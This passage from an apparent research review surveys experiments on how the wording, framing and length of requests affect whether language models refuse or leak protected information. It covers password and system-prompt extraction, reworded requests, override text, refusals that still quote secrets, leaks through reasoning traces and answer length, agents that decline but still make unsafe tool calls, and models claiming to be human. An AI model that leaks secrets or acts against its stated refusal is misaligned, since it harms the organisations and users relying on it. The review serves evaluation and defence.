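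Kim's figure of zero for unsafe text replies may be too low, because Kim detected them by searching for set expressions. Zhou and colleagues found that a similar method missed most of the unsafe replies in their data. The differences with tools are also uncertain. For harmful requests, the models saw a label naming the type of phrasing, so the label's effect can't be separated from that of the wording. In a follow-up, Kim removed the instruction to skip checks from the urgent phrasing. It still led to more unsafe actions than a neutral phrasing of similar length, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

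In Kim's example, a user asks an agent to transfer personal files without authorisation, and the agent declines in its reply but makes the unsafe tool calls anyway. Similarly, a model with email access could refuse to discuss the Leeds memo and still send it to someone. A tester who reads only the replies would count that as a successful refusal.

### The framing and the thing requested

More recent models also respond differently depending on how the same request is framed. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) wrote 24 scenarios in which a user seeks restricted biomedical information. They presented each scenario in four kinds of framing, with five variants of each, for a total of 480 prompts. An automatic grader counted a reply as detailed disclosure if it contained specific technical information, even if it opened with a refusal. The grader's four-level grades matched human labels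 for 91.2% of a sample of 250 replies.

The study's measure is close to a disclosure rate, since developers train models to withhold this kind of information. The table gives the overall rate for each system and the lowest and highest rates among the four framings and among six subject areas:

| System | Overall | Range across framings | Range across subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.2% | 5.8–13.3% | 0–30.0% |
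| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5% | 15.8–27.5% | 0–46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 33.3–38.3% | 17.5–60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.2% | 19.2–67.5% | 38.8–56.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 64.0% | 50.8–75.0% | 53.8–83.8% |

Framing made almost no difference to Gemini's average but a very large difference to DeepSeek's, so a developer can't assume that a result about phrasing from one model will hold for another. For every system except DeepSeek, the subject mattered more than the framing, which fits Heverin's conclusion about output types. However, the comparison slightly favours subjects, because each of the six subjects has only four scenarios, and averages of smaller groups vary more by chance.

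Zhu and colleagues sent each prompt once, at temperature 0. Their benchmark has no unframed requests, so the results can't show whether framing raises disclosure above what a direct question would produce. The provider blocked 93 of the 480 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol before the model replied, and the researchers counted these as refusals. Without them, the model's overall rate is 26.6%.

Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then complied every time with 263 of them. This rewriting changes the meaning, since an explanation is less useful than instructions. The results show that an apparent rewording can succeed because it asks for something milder.

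A model can also respond differently to the same request after refusing a larger one. In Jordan's main experiment, models received 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution, ten times under each condition. Claude Opus 5 complied in 29.3% of runs when asked directly, and in 65.8% when it had just refused a more extreme version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, compliance fell from 24.7% when asked directly to 1.7% after a refusal. Asking for a 200-word account of the memo after being refused a 2,000-word one is therefore a different test from asking for 200 words at the start, though Jordan's opinion requests can't show whether the earlier refusal would make a model more or less likely to comply.

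### Who the user claims to be

What users say about themselves can change how often a model refuses the same request. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, most of them after a short biography of the user. The model refused requests for conservative political arguments 44% of the time when users said they were conservative and 76% of the time when they said they were liberal. For liberal arguments, the rates were 68% for conservatives and 40% for liberals. The model also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, by 5 to 10 percentage points depending on the type of request.

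Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some users and not for others, so these rates are not typical of the model. For requests about dangerous or illegal information, two differently worded sets of biographies for the same ethnic group led to significantly different refusal rates. Some of the gaps between groups on those requests may therefore come from the particular biographies. Refusal rates for political requests did not differ significantly between the two sets.

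In a later study, *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on three text-classification tasks, with 15 identities and nine versions of the prompt. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the identity and the wording. They conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of identity. But their prompts asked how a person of a given identity would classify a text, whereas Li and colleagues described the user, so the later study does not directly overturn the earlier one.

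Wording can also have a large effect on particular models even when its average effect is small. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of the prompts that let it answer freely, compared with 23.5% across all the prompt versions, some of which demanded only a label.

Paraphrasing a claim about the user can help show whether the claim itself affects refusals or only its wording does. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) paraphrased statements that a request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Both the original statements and the paraphrases raised refusals well above the level without any statement, but the size of the increase was less stable. With the lawyer statement, Llama's refusals barely changed between versions (11 and 12 out of 200), while Apertus's went from 34 to 57. Testing only one version would have shown that refusals rose, but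 could have given a poor estimate of how much.

### Rewording the developer's and the judge's instructions

The wording of a developer's system prompt can also affect refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested four alternative system prompts with 36 requests about biological research. Across these prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other companies. A company that rewrites its confidentiality instruction may therefore need to repeat its tests, even if the new version seems to mean the same thing.

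The Claude models may have been stable because a separate filter produced their refusals, rather than because they follow differently worded instructions more consistently. In the main experiment, 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same safety code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute this pattern to the way users access the models rather than to the models themselves. If a separate filter produced those refusals, changing the system prompt would have little effect on them.

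The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model twelve versions of its instructions, some of which differed only in surface wording. Depending on the version, the judge rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful. That range is wider than most effects of rewording a request, so a tester who edits the judge's instructions between two sets of runs could easily mistake the effect of that edit for a change in the model.

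## Experiments in which a model guards a secret

In the most direct tests of disclosure, researchers give a model a secret, tell the model to keep it, and then ask for it. They know exactly what would count as a leak, so scoring depends less on a judge's opinion than it does in tests of harmful requests. They also know how many attempts failed, whereas outsiders rarely know this about leaks from commercial applications.

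### An early password test

In an informal experiment in 2023, five OpenAI models each played a character who had promised to keep a password secret. Another character then asked for the password indirectly. The experimenters ran each version of the scene 30 times at temperature 1. In one version they inserted an exchange in which the first character had already refused a direct request, and in another they also changed the characters' names. GPT-4's results varied widely:

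| Version | Runs in which GPT-4 kept the password | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect request only | 100% (30 of 30) | 89–100% |
| After refusing a direct request | 63% (19 of 30) | 46–78% |
| The same, with new names | 33% (10 of 30) | 19–51% |

The last column gives the range of true rates that fit each count reasonably well. If the inserted exchange made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 30 and 19 would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. The evidence that the names mattered is weaker. If they made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 19 and 10 would arise about 4% of the time, and the experimenters tried eleven versions, which made it more likely that a gap this large would appear somewhere by chance. With a third set of names, GPT-4 kept the password in 53% of runs.

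The effect depended on the topic of the inserted exchange. When it concerned the time of day, GPT-4 kept the password in every run. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept the password in 50% of runs with the indirect request alone and in 10% after the inserted refusal. With new names, these figures became 0% and 73%, a reversal the experimenters could not explain.

In the version where GPT-4 kept the password in 63% of runs at temperature 1, it disclosed the password at temperature 0. This can happen because temperature 0 uses greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, and those choices may not lead to the most likely outcome. Suppose one opening token, with a probability of 37%, leads to disclosure, and three others, with 21% each, lead to refusal. Most sampled replies will then refuse, but the greedy reply will disclose. A tester who chose temperature 0 to get a repeatable result would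 have overestimated the leak rate at temperature 1. If the 37% token led to refusal and the other three to disclosure, the same tester would have seen no leak, even though 63% of sampled replies would disclose the password.

### Direct requests for a secret

These models are long out of date, and later tests used many more secrets. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, gave twelve models 500 invented scenarios, a benchmark they call PasswordEval. In each scenario, the system prompt contains a confidential fact and a password. It tells the model to reveal the fact only to a user who supplies the password, and never to reveal the password itself. The researchers sent one request with the right password and one without it, at temperature 1, and a program searched the replies for the exact password and fact. The table shows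 nine of the models:

| Model | Revealed the password to a user without it | Revealed the fact to a user without the password | Answered correctly when the user had the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 8.8% | 5.0% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.0% | 1.6% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.6% | 1.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.6% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 83.4% |
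| o3 | 0% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0.2% | 95.4% |

The seven commercial models in the study leaked once in 3,500 replies combined. A model with no leaks in 500 replies could still have an average leak rate of up to about 0.6%, and a test with one reply per scenario cannot show whether a model leaks often in a few scenarios. The conditions also favoured the models, since Sam and colleagues added examples of correct replies to each prompt.

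A short password is easier to protect than a topic, which a model can disclose in many different words. *Keep Security!* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of 219 product, academic and committee meetings. For each discussion, GPT-4.1 wrote a policy that made one topic confidential and left another open. Ten models then answered 2,092 direct questions about the confidential topics. A judge model compared each reply with a summary of the forbidden content and found leaks in 8.1% of replies on average. Rates ranged from zero for o4-mini to 30.4% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o, which had leaked nothing in PasswordEval, leaked in 1.8% of its replies.

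### Indirect and reworded questions

Chang and colleagues also asked 2,092 indirect questions, whose full answers would cover both the open and the confidential topics. The average leak rate rose to 47.1%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1.8% to 56.7%, and o4-mini's from zero to 31.3%.

In the Leeds example, a policy might allow staff to discuss a new warehouse but not the plant closure, and a user might ask what management had decided about its northern sites. A good reply describes the warehouse and leaves out the closure. This is harder than declining a request for the closing date, because the model has to separate permitted from protected information as it writes. The indirect questions therefore change the scope of the request as well as its wording, so the 39-point gap does not isolate the effect of wording.

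A smaller test by Chang and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect of wording. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash the direct question in several other wordings, all aimed at the confidential topic. The leak rate was 3.1% when the question demanded that the model disclose something unreleased, and 56.3% when it asked in ordinary terms what the group had discussed. Four other wordings produced rates between 28% and 44%.

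These percentages fit a sample of 32 questions, with 1 leak for the first wording and 18 for the second. Even with so few questions, the confidence intervals (1–16% and 39–72%) don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Words such as "disclose" may have prompted the model to apply the policy.

Gemini 2.0 Flash leaked information in 10.4% of its replies to the benchmark's standard direct question and in 50.7% of its replies to the indirect questions. Much of that gap may come from the standard question's formal phrasing, since an ordinary wording of the direct question led to leaks at least as often as the indirect questions did. A company that tests only requests that sound like attempts to obtain secrets could miss the wordings its employees would use.

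Chang and colleagues also compared replies with and without the confidentiality policy and found that adding it did little to reduce leaks. Some questions that got safe replies without the policy led to leaks with it. Chang and colleagues suggest that models often ignore or misinterpret the policy. Chance could also explain some of the new leaks, since they report no repeat runs.

Adversarial wording affected models very differently in PasswordEval. Sam and colleagues placed the requests inside a fixed text designed to override the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate on requests without the password rose from zero to 59.6%, while GPT-4o still leaked nothing. But GPT-4o's rate of correct answers to authorised users, who had the password, fell from 83.4% to 37.8%.

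### A tournament with half a million encounters

The largest of these experiments was an assignment for a data science course at IIT Madras, an Indian university. In November 2025, each student wrote a system prompt to protect a code word and a request to extract it, both limited to 100 characters. According to *The Command Paradox*, an online analysis of the results, the organisers ran 730 defending prompts against 732 requests on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. The model leaked the code word in 17,549 of the 534,360 encounters, or 3.3%.

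Results varied widely around that average. The most successful request extracted the word from 443 of the 730 defences, or 60.7%, while at least ten defences never leaked it. Those ten told the model to refuse or give a fixed reply, whatever the user wrote. This protects the word but makes the model useless for anything else. Defences that also asked the model to be a helpful assistant leaked in 8.6% of encounters.

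Each pairing ran only once, so 60.7% is the share of defences that failed on a single attempt. A user who repeated the request might defeat many more.

The analysis also examines whether wording is linked to success. Requests containing several commands succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for those with fewer. Requests in capital letters succeeded 1.0% of the time, and polite or narrative requests 19.4%. The findings on defences are unclear because they conflict. According to the introduction, command-heavy defences leaked 38% more than the others, but in the later figures they leaked less (2.5% against 3.9%).

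These are correlations from one small model. The students chose their own wording, so polite and forceful requests may have differed in what they asked the model to produce as well as in tone. Some students also copied each other's prompts. The half a million encounters involved only 732 requests, so a few very successful requests could account for much of the apparent advantage of a style. To test the effect of politeness, a researcher would have to write polite and forceful versions of the same request and run each many times.

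*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports that testers who could adapt their requests to a model's replies got 296 of 363 models to disclose a secret at least once. This count doesn't show how often each of those models leaks.

### Deciding who may have the information

A model can keep a secret by refusing everyone, but most companies need some people to have access. In PasswordEval, GPT-4o never leaked to users without the password, but it failed to correctly answer about one in six users who gave the password. If only leaks were counted, GPT-4o would rank above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which leaked once in 500 replies but correctly answered far more of the authorised users.

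Hemken, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?*, studied this decision at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They used GPT-4o-mini to write fictional requests for company data, based on real emails from the energy company Enron, and turned 300 of them into dialogues as well. Half the requests deserved access and half did not. The models had to answer "allowed" or "denied". This is how often GPT-4o-mini decided correctly without seeing any worked examples:

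| Access rules shown to the model | Emails | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 63% |
| All the rules in the dataset | 78% | 66% |
| Only rules that allow access | 87% | 79% |
| Only rules that deny access | 64% | 55% |
| The one relevant rule | 84% | 81% |

The same decision therefore depended on how the developer presented the rules and on whether the request came as an email or a conversation. A model that denied every request would score 50%, so the low scores in the fourth row may reflect excessive caution. Accuracy counts both improper denials and improper approvals, so the low scores may also reflect improper approvals, the only errors that would expose data.

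The scoring checks for the words "allowed" and "denied", not for the protected data, so a reply that denied access and then quoted the requested figure would count as correct. It can also penalise a model for the format of its answer. Llama 3 scored below 50% when given no examples because it often failed to answer in the expected format.

Hemken and colleagues raised Llama 3's accuracy to as much as 98% by training it further on similar requests. The 23 students who took the same test reached 79% when they saw the relevant rule and 56% when they did not. The trained model scored 96% even without seeing a rule, so it may have learned patterns in the artificial emails, which Hemken and colleagues describe as repetitive. It might do much worse on a real company's requests.

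### Refusals that disclose

Sam and colleagues give an example of a failure in which a model says it can't reveal a location without the password and then states the password. They do not report how many replies took this form, but their figures suggest that it matters. Qwen3 4B revealed the password, the fact or both in 36.6% of replies to users without the password. It revealed the fact in 1.6% of replies, which leaves 35% that gave away only the password.

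A user could put that password in the next message. If Qwen3 4B then behaved as it did with other authorised users, about a third of users could obtain the fact in two messages. The 1.6% leak rate for the fact is accurate for a single message but greatly understates the risk over two.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, counted replies that refused a request but still disclosed protected information. They tested nine model set-ups, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on trade documents with confidential fields such as the exporter's identity. The models were given the protected values and told not to reveal them. They ran 20 adversarial tasks five times on each set-up and kept 895 of the 900 replies, because the wrong model had answered one task.

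Of these replies, 52 (5.8%) leaked a protected value. In 25 of them the model complied with the request, and in the other 27 it refused but quoted the value in its refusal. A tester who assumed that every refusal was safe would have counted only the 25 compliant replies and reported a leak rate of 2.8%.

An earlier round of the experiment gave a similar result: 24 of the 39 leaks came in refusals. Lee and Lee repeated the experiment because the first round had exposed some models to unrelated account information. The exact share of leaks that come in refusals remains uncertain, since the 52 leaks came from only 20 tasks and mostly from a few of the nine set-ups. Three set-ups produced no leaks. Even if the true share isn't exactly half, any test that counts every refusal as safe will miss these leaks.

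Such a test can also count harmless replies as failures. If R stands for a refusal and D for a disclosure, then

P(not R) = P(D) − P(R and D) + P(neither R nor D)

The share of replies that do not refuse equals the disclosure rate only if the last two terms happen to cancel. Otherwise, a comparison of refusal rates can even put two wordings in the wrong order. Suppose a tester runs each request for the Leeds memo 100 times and gets these results:

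| Request | Refuses and leaks | Refuses safely | Answers and leaks | Answers safely | Refusal rate | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 15 | 75 | 2 | 8 | 90% | 17% |
| 2,000 words | 2 | 68 | 5 | 25 | 70% | 7% |

The model leaks the secret more than twice as often in response to the shorter request, even though it also refuses that request more often. Judging safety by refusal rates would therefore be a mistake, and more runs would not correct it, because they would only make the rates more precise.

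The same problem affects measures of consistency. Twenty refusals give a prompt a perfect score on Larsen's stability index even if ten of them quote the secret. Conversely, a prompt can flip between refusals and vague answers without disclosing anything. Testers need to label refusal and disclosure separately for each reply and then calculate the variation in each.

### Finding the secret in a reply

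A search for the exact secret catches refusals that quote it and gives the same result every time. It works well for a password but less well for a memo, because "the Yorkshire site shuts in spring" reveals much of the Leeds plan without using any of its key words. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found that a secret word can influence the theme of a story that never mentions it. Lee and Lee built 16 difficult records. In some, the protected value appeared in free text, in a scanned attachment or only in part, and in others a reader could work it out from other fields. A literal search could detect the value in seven of the records and could not be used on the other nine.

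A judge model can recognise a paraphrase, but it also makes mistakes. People checked 84 of the replies in Chang and colleagues' study and agreed with the judge about leakage in 79. For a document like the memo, a tester could search for names and dates first and then have a judge compare the remaining replies with the confidential passages.

The tester also has to search everything the user can see. In PasswordEval, Qwen3 14B revealed the password in 4.6% of its final replies but in 91.6% of its reasoning traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash never revealed it in a final reply, but 69.2% of the reasoning summaries that Google's interface returned contained it. A product that displays this reasoning would disclose the password even when the model refuses in its final reply.

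Reasoning did not make the final replies safer either. When Sam and colleagues turned it on, the three Qwen models' accuracy on requests without a password fell by 4 to 8 percentage points.

Developers can avoid many of these leaks by keeping protected values away from the model. In another experiment with the same nine set-ups, Lee and Lee compared instructions in the prompt with software that removed the protected fields before the model received the document. With instructions alone, the model leaked protected values in 56 of 219 adversarial trials and in 5 of 220 trials with ordinary requests that did not ask for them. With the software, it leaked none in 439 trials. But the software removed only named fields, and it left the value in all seven of the difficult records that a search could check.

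## Experiments on the length and form of the requested answer

Two hypotheses could explain why a request for 2,000 words about the Leeds memo might produce more leaks than a request for 200 words. Under the decision hypothesis, the requested length changes whether the model answers at all. Under the accumulation hypothesis, the model is equally likely to answer both requests, but a longer answer has more passages in which a leak can occur.

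Suppose that every 100 words carry a 1% chance of revealing the closing date, whatever the rest of the reply contains. The chance of at least one leak in a reply of n words is then

1 − 0.99^(n/100)

This gives 2% for 200 words and 18% for 2,000 words. But the decision hypothesis can produce the same two figures. Suppose that refusals never leak, that half of all other replies do, and that those leaks always come in the first 200 words. If the model refuses 96% of the short requests and 64% of the long ones, the leak rates are again 2% and 18%:

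| Hypothesis | Words requested | Refusals | Leaks in the first 200 words | Leaks anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 200 | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Decision | 2,000 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| Accumulation | 200 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Accumulation | 2,000 | 0% | 2% | 18% |

A tester can tell the hypotheses apart by counting refusals separately and noting where each leak first appears. If leaks simply accumulate, the first 200 words of a long reply should contain a leak no more often than a complete short reply. Both hypotheses could be partly true.

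The 18% figure assumes that each passage leaks independently of the others. If one run in ten has a 10% chance of leaking per 100 words and the other nine never leak, the overall rate is about 2% at 200 words but only 9% at 2,000. A rise well short of ninefold would not rule out the risk accumulating with length.

### A 50-word limit

Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, tested how a word limit affects leaks. They gave the open model Qwen 2.5 14B a set of invented company records that mixed public and confidential facts, and rules on what each of four roles, from intern to executive, was allowed to learn. A reply counted as a leak if it revealed any fact above the user's level.

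Adding a 50-word limit to the system prompt cut the leak rate from 46.5% to 23.9%. The rate fell from 6.3% to 2.4% for a version of the model that Srivastav and colleagues had trained to match the level of detail in its answers to the user's role.

This is good evidence that shorter answers leak less often, at least in this model, but it doesn't show why. The study didn't count refusals separately. Accuracy stayed at about 90%, but justified refusals count as correct, so the score can't show whether the limit made the model refuse more often.

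The leak rate fell less than it would have if every word carried the same, independent chance of a leak. Averaged across the four roles, the untrained model's replies shrank from about 117 words to 30, which should have cut the leak rate to about 15% on that assumption, but it fell only to 23.9%. Perhaps the model tended to leak early in its replies, or the leaks came mostly from certain questions. Replies to interns fell from 96 words to 28 but still contained almost as many figures, such as dates and sums of money (1.7 on average, down from 1.9). Not all of those figures were necessarily confidential, but the model clearly didn't cut every kind of content equally.

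Training also mattered more than length. When Srivastav and colleagues removed the training reward for giving each role the right level of detail, the model's replies averaged 51 to 62 words, but 29.8% of them leaked. The fully trained model wrote 98 to 376 words, depending on the role, and leaked in 6.3% of replies.

These replies were mostly much shorter than those in the Leeds example, and the word limit came from the developer rather than the user.

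### Required warnings at four lengths

Han (2026) varied answer length more systematically in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. In that study, however, the disclosure rate is how often the model included warnings that Korean investment rules call for, such as the warning that investors may lose their principal. A high rate is therefore desirable, and the study is evidence about protected information only by analogy.

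Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to write in a shorter, plainer style. The median length of its replies to a set of general prompts fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. On the investment prompts, the model included 6.1% of the required warnings, down from 27.6%, according to the stricter of two automatic searches.

To test whether brevity explained the drop, Han told both the original and the retrained model to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The gap between the models shrank from about 22 percentage points to 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters, and was indistinguishable from zero at 100 and 200. Han concludes that length is enough to reproduce most of the drop, but not that it caused the drop in the original comparison.

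The result at 100 characters may be less informative than it looks. If neither model had room for the warnings, the gap between them would be small regardless of training, and Han reports only the gaps, not each model's rate. Han also could not confirm afterwards which model had produced which replies in the disclosure tests.

Han trained a third model to include the warnings, and its rate of including them was 60 to 82 points higher than the original model's at every length. At the 800-character setting, its median reply was 620 characters, compared with 1,062 for the original. As in the 50-word test, what the model had learned to include mattered more than the length of its reply.

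None of these models had a reason to withhold the warnings, so the experiment shows how length affects information that a model is free to give. That is close to the accumulation hypothesis, but the experiment can't test whether length changes a decision to refuse.

### Stories, jokes and essays

The kind of text a user requests can matter as much as its length. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ari Holtzman and Peter West gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a story, a joke or an essay. A second copy of the same model then saw two texts written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given secret word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

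No story contained the secret word itself, but the guesser often picked correctly. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. These are the results for the five models that wrote all four kinds of text:

| Writer | Stories (about 450 words) | Long jokes (about 450 words) | Essays (about 380 words) | Short jokes (about 12 words) |
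|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 56.7% | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 59.8% | 53.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 70.0% | 51.2% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 71.9% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 43.3% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

The short jokes revealed almost nothing to the guesser, while four of the five models leaked through stories. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the essays were nearly as long as the stories, yet only Llama's leaked clearly.

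Holtzman and West suggest that the essay's fixed structure of an introduction, three arguments and a conclusion leaves less room for the secret to influence the text. Llama's essays leaked the secret through their topics. When the secret was "violin", Llama wrote about live music.

The short jokes may have been safe because they were stock jokes, not because they were short. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. A 12-word description of an invented place might leak more than these jokes did, but the study didn't test this.

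The stories suggest a third possibility besides decision and accumulation. The model probably makes a single revealing choice near the start, such as setting the story in a lighthouse, and the later paragraphs repeat that clue without adding much. Showing the guesser only the first 50 words of each story would test this.

Each model had 420 trials on stories, but these reused the same 15 stories, one for each secret word. The trials are therefore not independent, and treating them as independent in significance tests overstates the certainty of the results. Two further sets of 15 words do support the main result, as the four models that leaked in the original test scored between 60% and 78% on them.

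A score of 79% is also not a disclosure rate, because the guesser already had the word and only had to match it to a story. In a harder test, the guesser had up to 20 tries to name the word without any options. Successes in this test do count as disclosures, and the guesser succeeded in 14 of 30 trials for Opus, 8 of 30 for Llama and 1 of 30 for GPT-5.4.

The results may not apply directly to a business document. The prompts contained little besides the secret word, so that word had an unusually strong influence on what the models wrote. A long memo and a specific question would give a model much more to write about.

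### Why hiding a word can reveal it

Telling the models to keep the word secret helped. When the prompt gave them a word without asking for secrecy, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for every model in the table except Opus. The secrecy instruction lowered that by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by 57 points for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the guesser was right 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

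Holtzman and West then gave the models a stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. The guesser's score fell well below chance (50%) for six of the seven models, including Opus (25.0%) and GPT-5.4 (8.8%), and stayed near chance for DeepSeek.

A score of 8.8% can still give the secret away, because someone who always chose the story the guesser rejected would be right about nine times out of ten. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at more than ninety miles an hour. A reader looking for patience would choose the other story, but one who knew that Opus was avoiding the word might recognise its opposite.

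A secret leaves no trace only if the model is equally likely to write any given text whatever the secret is:

P(y | s) = P(y | s′), for every text y and every pair of secrets s and s′

Avoiding the subject breaks this condition just as hinting at it does. For example, under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories mainly in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse". Someone who had read several of its stories could have noticed the exception.

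Reversing the guesses only works for a reader who knows about the instruction. When Holtzman and West told a new guesser to look for conspicuous absences, it beat chance for only two of the six models tested this way, Opus (59.5%) and Grok 4 (69.8%). The stronger instruction also made the word much harder to name outright, as successful guesses fell from 45 of 210 to 2 of 210 across all seven models. That is a real improvement for a company worried about an ordinary reader learning its secret.

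### Answer length as a clue

The length of an answer can carry information about a secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then trained separate programs, called decoders, to guess the number from the models' answers to unrelated requests.

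In one test, the secret was a single digit and the requests came from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers deleted every digit from the answers, then used a decoder to guess the secret from the answers' length alone. It was right 41% of the time for GPT-5.4, 51% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance, so length probably did carry information about the secret, although each model's figure comes from only 80 trials.

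The decoder exploits small differences in length that depend on the secret. These differences could exist among short answers or long ones, so longer answers don't necessarily leak more. A request for exactly 200 words might even reduce the differences, because it leaves the model less room to vary the length, but Fairoze and colleagues did not test this.

An ordinary reader couldn't use the clue either, because an attacker first has to collect many answers from the same model with known secrets and train a decoder on them. The method also needs a limited set of possible secrets, such as the twelve possible months of the Leeds closure, so it wouldn't work for the wording of the memo.

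The form of the request also mattered. With two-digit secrets, lists of random numbers revealed the most and open-ended writing revealed almost nothing. Holtzman and West found the reverse for secret words, which leaked through stories. This is probably because a secret affects an answer most when the request calls for similar material. If so, asking for an overview of the company's northern sites would be more likely to reveal information from the Leeds memo than asking for a poem of the same length.

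### Longer and more forceful instructions

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the models reveal secret numbers by avoiding them. A model that lists random two-digit numbers but never writes 42 may be protecting 42. If they are right, a more forceful secrecy instruction should make the number easier to recover, and it did for most of the models that leaked. When the researchers replaced a one-line instruction with a long, formal policy, the decoder's accuracy per digit rose from 5% to 64% for Opus and from 17% to 62% for GPT-5.4. It stayed near 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

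The researchers trained the decoder on answers given under another instruction and did not retrain it. It might therefore have failed in some cases under the one-line instruction because the pattern had changed rather than disappeared. The policy was also both longer and more forceful, so the comparison can't show whether length or forcefulness mattered.

The same difficulty affects a study of whether chatbots admit to being AI. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Are you a human?" under 35 system prompts, running each combination ten times. As in Han's study, disclosure is desirable here. Giving a model a human character, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, lowered disclosure from almost 100% to below 50% for most models. Extending the system prompt to about 200 words generally lowered it further, most of all when the prompt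 gave the model a character but did not tell it to stay in character.

The extra words in the longer prompts described the character's hobbies, tone and manner of speaking, and told the model to answer like an average member of the public. A more detailed human character could itself make a model more likely to claim to be human. To isolate the effect of length, Gausen and colleagues would have needed long prompts whose extra text had nothing to do with identity.

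For a company protecting a memo, both studies suggest that a longer instruction isn't simply a stronger version of a short one.

### The missing test of 200 and 2,000 words

None of these experiments both varied the number of words a user asked for and counted refusals and leaks separately. The 50-word test comes closest, but its limit was in the system prompt and it did not report refusals.

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes, could fill the gap. It would use many invented memos, each with its own protected facts, and vary three things:

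| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Length requested by the user | 200 words or 2,000 words |
| Scope requested by the user | The main points or every detail |
| Developer's instruction | Keep the memo confidential or no restriction |

These produce eight combinations, and the tester would run each in several phrasings, many times per phrasing. Separating length from scope matters because a request for 2,000 words usually implies a request for more detail. If leaks rise when the user asks for only the main points in 2,000 words, the increase can't come from an explicit request for every detail. The unrestricted version shows how often a fact appears at each length when the model is free to include it. If a closing date appears in 60% of the unrestricted short accounts and all of the unrestricted long ones, it would probably appear more often in long replies even if the confidentiality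 instruction worked equally well at both lengths.

For each reply, the tester would record whether it refused, which protected facts it disclosed, where the first one appeared and how many words it contained. The position of the first leak shows whether the chance of a leak built up over the reply or the model chose early to include the fact. Comparing refusal counts shows whether asking for a longer answer changed how often the model refused.

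The main comparison should use the length requested, as Han did, not the length of the reply. Refusals are usually short, so sorting replies by their actual length would put most refusals in the short group and make short answers look safer than they are. The tester also shouldn't compare leak rates only among the replies that answer, because if the longer request leads the model to answer about more sensitive memos, the two groups of answers will cover different memos.

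The tester shouldn't enforce the shorter length by cutting replies off, because that could remove a leak from the last sentence. The tester can still examine the first 200 words of each long reply separately. If leaks are as rare there as in the complete short replies, and refusals are equally common at both lengths, the additional leaks come from the additional text. If leaks are more common in those first 200 words, the request for 2,000 words made the model more likely to disclose protected information from the start of its reply.

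## Explanations from the workings of the model

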